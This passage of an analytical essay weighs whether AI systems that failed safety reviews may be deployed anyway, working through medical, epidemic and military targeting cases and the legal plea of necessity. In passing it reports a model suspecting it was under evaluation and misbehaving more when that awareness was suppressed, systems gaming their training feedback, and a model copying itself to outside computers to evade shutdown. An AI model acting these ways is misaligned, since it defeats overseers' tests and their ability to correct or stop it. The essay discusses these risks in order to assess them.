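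This is the best argument for overriding a refusal, but it needs better evidence than two averages. The 80 patients the system misses may not be among the 120 the doctors miss. If most of them are young people with unusual symptoms whose illness a doctor would have recognised, the hospital would be exchanging one group of victims for another. The hospital also has to compare the system with the best alternative it could adopt, which might be a second doctor on the night shift. But if someone independent has tested both methods on the same patients, and the system does better for every large group, a refusal that rests only on the 5% standard is hard to defend.

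### When the review is at fault

A standard can also be too high or measure the wrong thing. A reviewer might demand 99% accuracy on a task where trained staff reach 96%, or test a system on incomplete old records when the hospital's current records are complete. The system then fails for reasons that have little to do with its safety in use.

But people whose system has just failed have an obvious motive to criticise the test, and a bad test can pass an unsafe system as well as fail a safe one. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a paper from an American defence think tank, describes two systems that did well in training without learning the task. Researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects, using feedback from people who watched through a camera, and the arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. The other system was trained to reach a coin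 that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When researchers moved the coin, the system still went to the right-hand end.

A flawed test is therefore a reason to run a better one. Someone with no stake in the system should correct the standard, apply the correction to every similar system, and retest the disputed point. An operator can hardly claim that it had no time if this takes three days, but it has a stronger case for limited use in the meantime if it takes a year.

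### When a rival will deploy anyway

People who justify using a failed system by pointing to a rival make two claims. One is that refusing prevents no harm, because somebody else will cause it anyway. OpenAI's rival clause rests partly on this reasoning, which holds only if the rival's system would do the same harm to the same people. If two armies each have a targeting system that mistakes lorries for rocket launchers, their errors add up, so an army that doesn't use its system spares the people it would have hit.

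The other claim is that refusing a system causes harm of its own, because whoever holds back falls behind. Flournoy (2023), a former senior Pentagon official, warned that the United States could lose its military superiority unless the Pentagon adopted responsible AI faster. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a 2026 debate between Harvard students in which one team argued that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk, and that an imperfect strategy today is better than a perfect one tomorrow. If losing a war would kill far more people than a faulty system would, a country might reasonably accept the faults.

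Suppose two armies each have an unreliable system. An army that deploys its system gains 5 and makes its rival lose 5, but it also loses 3 to the system's faults. If only one army deploys, it ends up 2 ahead and its rival loses 5. If both deploy, the advantages cancel and each loses 3. Each army is therefore 2 better off deploying whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Neither army can reach that better outcome by giving up its system alone, but an agreement that both sides can verify might allow them to.

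If the damage from the faults is 6 instead, an army whose rival deploys loses 6 by deploying too and only 5 by holding back, so it should hold back. The rival's choice matters less than whether the system's advantage is larger than the damage it does to its own side. CNAS gives an example of such damage from 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* also warns that fielding AI too quickly without safeguards can expose weaknesses for adversaries to exploit.

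One version of the argument for speed weakens the case for skipping a review. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that once models are good enough, the advantage lies in deploying them quickly, giving them operational data and connecting them to command systems. A three-month lead in model performance can then disappear. If so, an army that already has a good older model in place loses little by testing the newest one for another month. The argument for speed is stronger for an army that has no usable model.

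### What the Pentagon's claim would need

Hegseth wrote in the Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The US Navy has since adopted the same position, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

Hegseth gave no evidence for the claim, and it is too general to test. Every current model is imperfectly aligned, so the claim covers both a model that pads its reports and one that picks the wrong targets. "Not moving fast enough" could mean a delay of a day or a year. The claim may well be true for some systems and delays and false for others.

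Suppose the army is considering a 30-day test of a new planning aid. It expects four more soldiers to die in those 30 days without the aid than with it. A serious fault in the aid would kill 60 people before anyone noticed, and the test has an 80% chance of finding such a fault. The test saves more lives than it loses if the chance of a serious fault is above 4/(0.8 × 60), or about 8%. Below that, the memo is right about this aid. If the testers could do the same work in five days, fewer soldiers would die because of the delay, and the threshold would fall to about 1.4%. Faster testing can therefore greatly reduce the conflict between speed and safety.

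The Pentagon could estimate each of these quantities. Exercises in which some units have the aid and others don't would show how much a delay hurts performance. Records of past reviews would show how often testers find serious faults, and accident reports would show how much damage such faults do. A fair study would also count reviews that delayed a sound system and found nothing.

The memo instead orders officials to measure mainly how fast they deploy AI and how quickly it speeds up operations. Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, object that success under this approach depends on the rate of adoption and not on reliability or performance. The objection is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact". But he did not define them or order a count of errors or accidents. Speed alone can be misleading.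 The Decoder mentions a Navy program that reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes, but the time saved does not show whether the plans are as good as before.

Confident claims about military technology have failed such checks before. The Pentagon and its contractors claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target. A government audit of the 1991 Gulf War, cited by Abou-Elias and Hartung, found that the air force had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target it destroyed.

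Critics of military AI have no such study either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* points out that both supporters and opponents of adoption make claims that need more evidence. There is some sign that practitioners are uneasy. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 people, most of them current or former US government employees. Of those who answered both relevant questions, 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey. These questions concerned AI in general, so the answers do not show how much harm a month's delay would do in a war.

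### People who bear the risk without the benefit

Adding up lives saved and lost leaves out whose lives they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Health Ethics* notes that the burdens and benefits of public health often seem to fall unevenly on different groups. False matches from the police face search fell more heavily on Black people and women, while the police got the leads. People who gain from a system and bear little of its risk tend to accept too much risk on behalf of others.

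Asking for consent would help, but emergencies often make this impossible, and officials may then want to assume that people would have agreed. Under international law, a state must actually express its consent, and nobody may presume it just because the state would have agreed if asked, according to the commentary published by the United Nations. A hospital cannot apply such a strict rule to an unconscious patient, but it can ask patients' representatives before an emergency which risks they would accept.

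Supporters of using the system can reply that a refusal also imposes risks without consent, since nobody asked the 40 patients whose strokes the doctors would miss. They are right, so lack of consent can't decide the matter alone. But it is a reason to prefer uses in which the people who bear the risk also get the benefit, and to demand stronger evidence for other uses.

### Rare failures and permanent harm

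The figures in a calculation like the 30-day test are least reliable for the worst outcomes, because a record without failures is weak evidence about rare ones. To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, all under conditions that resemble real use.

Safety tests may not reveal an AI system's faults. CNAS reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, showed signs of suspecting it was being tested over 80% of the time in some alignment evaluations, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more. CNAS also thinks hidden faults may be more likely to appear in war, because conditions are unfamiliar and an enemy is trying to cause confusion.

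But an unknown probability may be low. Nobody knows precisely how often exhausted nurses make fatal mistakes during an epidemic either, and a reviewer who refused everything with an unknown risk would refuse every new medicine. The operator can often limit the damage without knowing the probability, for example by having the model advise on only 50 patients in a week, so that it can harm at most those 50.

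Such limits work only if the operator can stop the system and repair what it did. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of being sound, which brings a benefit of 10, and a 10% chance of having a fault that does permanent harm of 50. Using it now is worth 9 − 5, or 4, on average. If waiting a month does harm of 2 but reveals whether the fault exists, waiting is worth 9 − 2, or 7. If the operator could repair most of the damage, reducing the fault's harm to 5, using the system now would be worth 9 − 0.5, or 8.5, and waiting would be a mistake. The risk of permanent harm can therefore justify a delay that an equally likely but repairable harm would not.

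Refusals can also do permanent harm, since a patient may die during the month's wait. The decision should depend on whether the people making it can still correct a mistake before it grows. CNAS's clearest example of a possibly irreversible harm is a model that copies itself to outside computers and keeps running there, because its operators then lose most of their ability to change it or shut it down. Only some capable models with the right access could do this, so this risk is not a reason to refuse a simple program that forecasts hospital admissions.

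### What an override does to the next refusal

An override also affects people who were not involved in it. Suppose operators gain 40 if they get a refused system approved, and lose 4 by fighting the refusal, whether or not they win. They will fight only if they think their chance of winning is above 10%. If one prominent override raises their estimate from 5% to 15%, all of them will fight, including those with the most dangerous systems. Operators who expect to win may also stop keeping a fallback, and the break-even calculation for the ambulance service showed how much can be lost without one.

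Some overrides may discourage later ones, because people may secretly break a rule that allows no exceptions. When an override depends on unusual facts and is publicly recorded, other operators can see that they won't get one unless their facts are similar. The argument from precedent is therefore much stronger against secret or casual overrides than against well-documented ones. It also needs evidence, because nobody has measured how AI operators respond when they see a refusal overturned.

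### Needs that the operator created

Someone who has got rid of the alternatives can easily plead necessity. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles on what follows when a state breaks an international obligation, deals with this problem in Article 25.

Under that article, a state may plead necessity only if breaking the obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the other states concerned or of the international community as a whole. Even if a state meets these conditions, it cannot plead necessity if the obligation excludes that plea, or if the state "has contributed to the situation of necessity". According to the commission's commentary, the contribution must be substantial, not minor or incidental.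 The commentary also explains that, because breaking the obligation must be the "only way", the plea fails if another lawful course is open, even a more expensive or less convenient one.

In *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice applied these ideas to a dispute over dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary had agreed in a 1977 treaty to build them with Czechoslovakia, but in 1989 it suspended and then abandoned its part of the work, citing danger to the environment. The court accepted that necessity can excuse a breach but rejected Hungary's plea. It was not convinced that abandoning the work was Hungary's only option, and it found that Hungary had helped to bring about the situation. It also held that a state is not the sole judge of whether the conditions for necessity are met.

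An ambulance service that closes its manual desk to save money, and then says it cannot do without a faulty AI system, has contributed substantially to its own need for the system, unlike a hospital overwhelmed by a new disease.

Article 25 is only an analogy here, because it covers what one state owes another, while most AI safety reviews concern what a company or a public body owes its customers or citizens. The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only "took note" of them in 2001, though the court treats the plea of necessity as part of customary law. A hospital's waiver depends on the law and rules that govern the hospital. The plea is even weaker in war. *Necessity defence*, an entry in the legal casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that humanitarian law is already written for emergencies and allows the plea only where a rule expressly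 provides for it.

A serious objection to applying the principle to AI is that if the reviewer refuses the ambulance service's plea, the people who suffer are the callers, who did not close the desk. The commission's articles give this objection some support. Article 24, on distress, covers someone who breaks an obligation in order to save lives, such as a pilot who lands abroad without permission because an engine has failed. A state's own conduct rules out this defence only if the danger is "due" to that conduct, a more lenient test that the commission chose in order to give priority to saving lives. The defence also fails if the act is likely to create a comparable or greater danger.

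It is probably best to judge the callers' claim separately from the operator's. The callers' need is real whoever caused it, so the service might use the faulty system briefly if it has no other way to answer them. The operator should then be held responsible for what it did, and could have to compensate the people the system harms, reopen the desk by a fixed date and pay a charge large enough to remove the saving. In the Danube case, Hungary accepted that it would have had to compensate its partner even if its plea had succeeded.

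### Six questions to ask

Public health officials have long needed tests of this kind. Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, proposed five conditions for a measure that overrides other moral claims. It has to be effective, proportionate and necessary, infringe those claims as little as possible, and have a public justification. Some of them thought even "necessity" was too strong a word. A test for AI systems that failed a safety review can be just as short:

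1. Is the need real? The operator should show how long a replacement would take, how much performance it would lose until then, and whether its own decisions caused the need.
2. Is there no safer means? Possible alternatives include another system, manual work, a narrower use of the same system, and combinations of these.
3. Who bears the risk? The answer should identify the people whom the known fault would harm, and say whether they also benefit and had any voice in the decision.
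4. Can anyone undo the harm? Somebody has to notice the errors in time and be able to correct them.
5. When does the use end? There should be a date and a result that would end it sooner.
6. Who answers for it? A named official should sign the decision, with the reviewer's objection attached, and somebody should be able to compensate the victims.

It is wrong to use the system if the need is not real or a safer means would do. The answers to the third and fourth questions determine how strong the rest of the case has to be, since risking permanent harm to people who get no benefit requires far better evidence than risking a brief inconvenience to the system's own users. The last two questions concern things the operator controls, so it has no excuse for leaving them unanswered.

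### A forecasting model in an epidemic

A new lung disease is spreading through a region with twelve hospitals. Each week, officials forecast which hospitals will run short of ventilators and move the spare ones there. They assume next week will be like last week, and 30% of their forecasts are wrong. An AI model is wrong in 12% of its forecasts for the nine city hospitals but 36% for the three rural ones, where doctors test few people for the disease. The reviewer refuses the model because of its rural results.

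The need is real because hospitals are filling up, the disease is new, and the officials have not dismantled anything. Nobody can build and test a better model in less than four months.

A safer option is to use the model for the cities and the present method for the rural hospitals. Over eight weeks the officials make 96 forecasts, and they can expect about 29 errors with the present method alone, about 17 with the model alone, and about 16 with this combination. No hospital would get worse forecasts than it does now.

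City patients bear most of the remaining risk and also get most of the benefit. Rural patients could lose out indirectly if officials send every spare ventilator where the forecasts are more reliable, so the region should reserve some for the rural hospitals. A patient may die because of a wrong forecast before anyone corrects it. But the officials learn within a week how many patients came, and they can move a ventilator in a few hours.

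The regional health director signs an eight-week permission to use the model and publishes its forecasts alongside the actual admissions. The permission ends early if the model does worse than the old method for two weeks running. Using the model on these terms is right, even though it failed its review.

### A targeting aid in a war

An army's towns are under rocket attack. Its analysts study drone images, find the enemy's launchers and pass the locations to the artillery. An AI aid can search far more images, but it failed its review because it sometimes mistakes water tankers and farm lorries for launchers, especially when the enemy uses smoke and decoys. The army could let the aid choose targets, or use it only to decide which images the analysts look at first. With invented figures, each week would look like this:

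| Method | Ordinary conditions | Smoke and decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 19 launchers hit, 1 wrong strike | 18 launchers hit, 2 wrong strikes |
| Aid sorts images, analysts choose targets | 38 launchers hit, 2 wrong strikes | 36 launchers hit, 4 wrong strikes |
| Aid chooses targets | 51 launchers hit, 9 wrong strikes | 42 launchers hit, 18 wrong strikes |

The need is as real as in the epidemic, since every launcher the army misses may kill people in its towns. But a safer use of the same aid doubles the number of launchers hit and adds only one or two wrong strikes a week. Letting the aid choose targets would hit 13 more launchers in ordinary conditions, but would also cause seven more wrong strikes. With smoke and decoys, it would hit six more launchers and cause 14 more wrong strikes. The enemy decides whether to use smoke and decoys, and it will use more decoys once it sees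 that they work.

The people in the lorries bear the risk of a wrong strike, but they get none of the protection and nobody asked them. Nobody can undo a strike, and the army may not even learn of its errors, because its soldiers often can't visit the place they hit. If so, a rule that ended the system's use after a set number of wrong strikes would rarely take effect. The harm also grows with the number of strikes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, while the Maven system was speeding up targeting. At that scale, each percentage point of error would mean about 130 wrong targets, though this calculation does not show how many errors there were.

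Real cases give some reason to fear such errors. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, reports that inaccurate AI-generated intelligence about militants' identities and locations informed Israeli strikes in Gaza that killed scores of civilians. Requiring a person to approve each target is only a partial remedy. Futurism quotes analysts who warn that commanders "may become too willing to defer to algorithmic recommendations". The analysts in the safer arrangement could also become too willing to defer, so the army should regularly slip images of known lorries into their work and count how many they wrongly approve as targets.

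It may also be unclear who answers for a wrong strike. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover systems that only recommend targets. An American commander could therefore field such an aid without the senior review that the directive requires for many weapons. In the invented case, a general could accept responsibility for the risk in writing and set a date to stop using the aid, but this would not make up for the other answers. The army should not let the aid choose targets, but may let it sort images if the planted lorries show that the analysts still catch its mistakes.

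### Where people would still disagree

Some people would let the aid choose targets in ordinary conditions. They could argue that 13 more launchers a week is a large gain, and that an option without it is not a real alternative. On the figures above, the gain outweighs the harm from wrong strikes if a wrong strike does less than about 1.9 times as much harm as leaving a launcher in place. With smoke and decoys, that threshold falls to about 0.4, so they also have to believe that the army would notice the decoys and switch the aid off in time.

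Others would reject this way of counting. A government has special duties to its own citizens, and some people think it may therefore give their lives more weight than those of strangers. Others think an army that knows of a method that kills fewer bystanders may not use a deadlier one to save its own people, even if that would save more lives overall. Better tests of the aid would not settle this disagreement. Answering the six questions would not make an unlawful attack lawful either.

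The epidemic case becomes harder if the region had closed its forecasting office two years earlier to save money. Its patients would need the model just as much. Someone who cares most about those patients would still allow its use and charge the region afterwards, while someone more concerned about the next epidemic might refuse, so that other regions keep their offices open. The choice depends on whether the charge would be large enough to deter other regions from closing theirs, and whether anyone would collect it from a region that has just come through an epidemic.

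People can also disagree about what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the reviewer had tested the forecasting model on only 40 old forecasts, too few to show much about its accuracy at any one hospital. A cautious director would wait for more results, while a bolder one would start using the model at two city hospitals and compare its forecasts with actual admissions every week. They might agree on every fact and disagree only about whether the burden of proof falls on the model's supporters or its critics.
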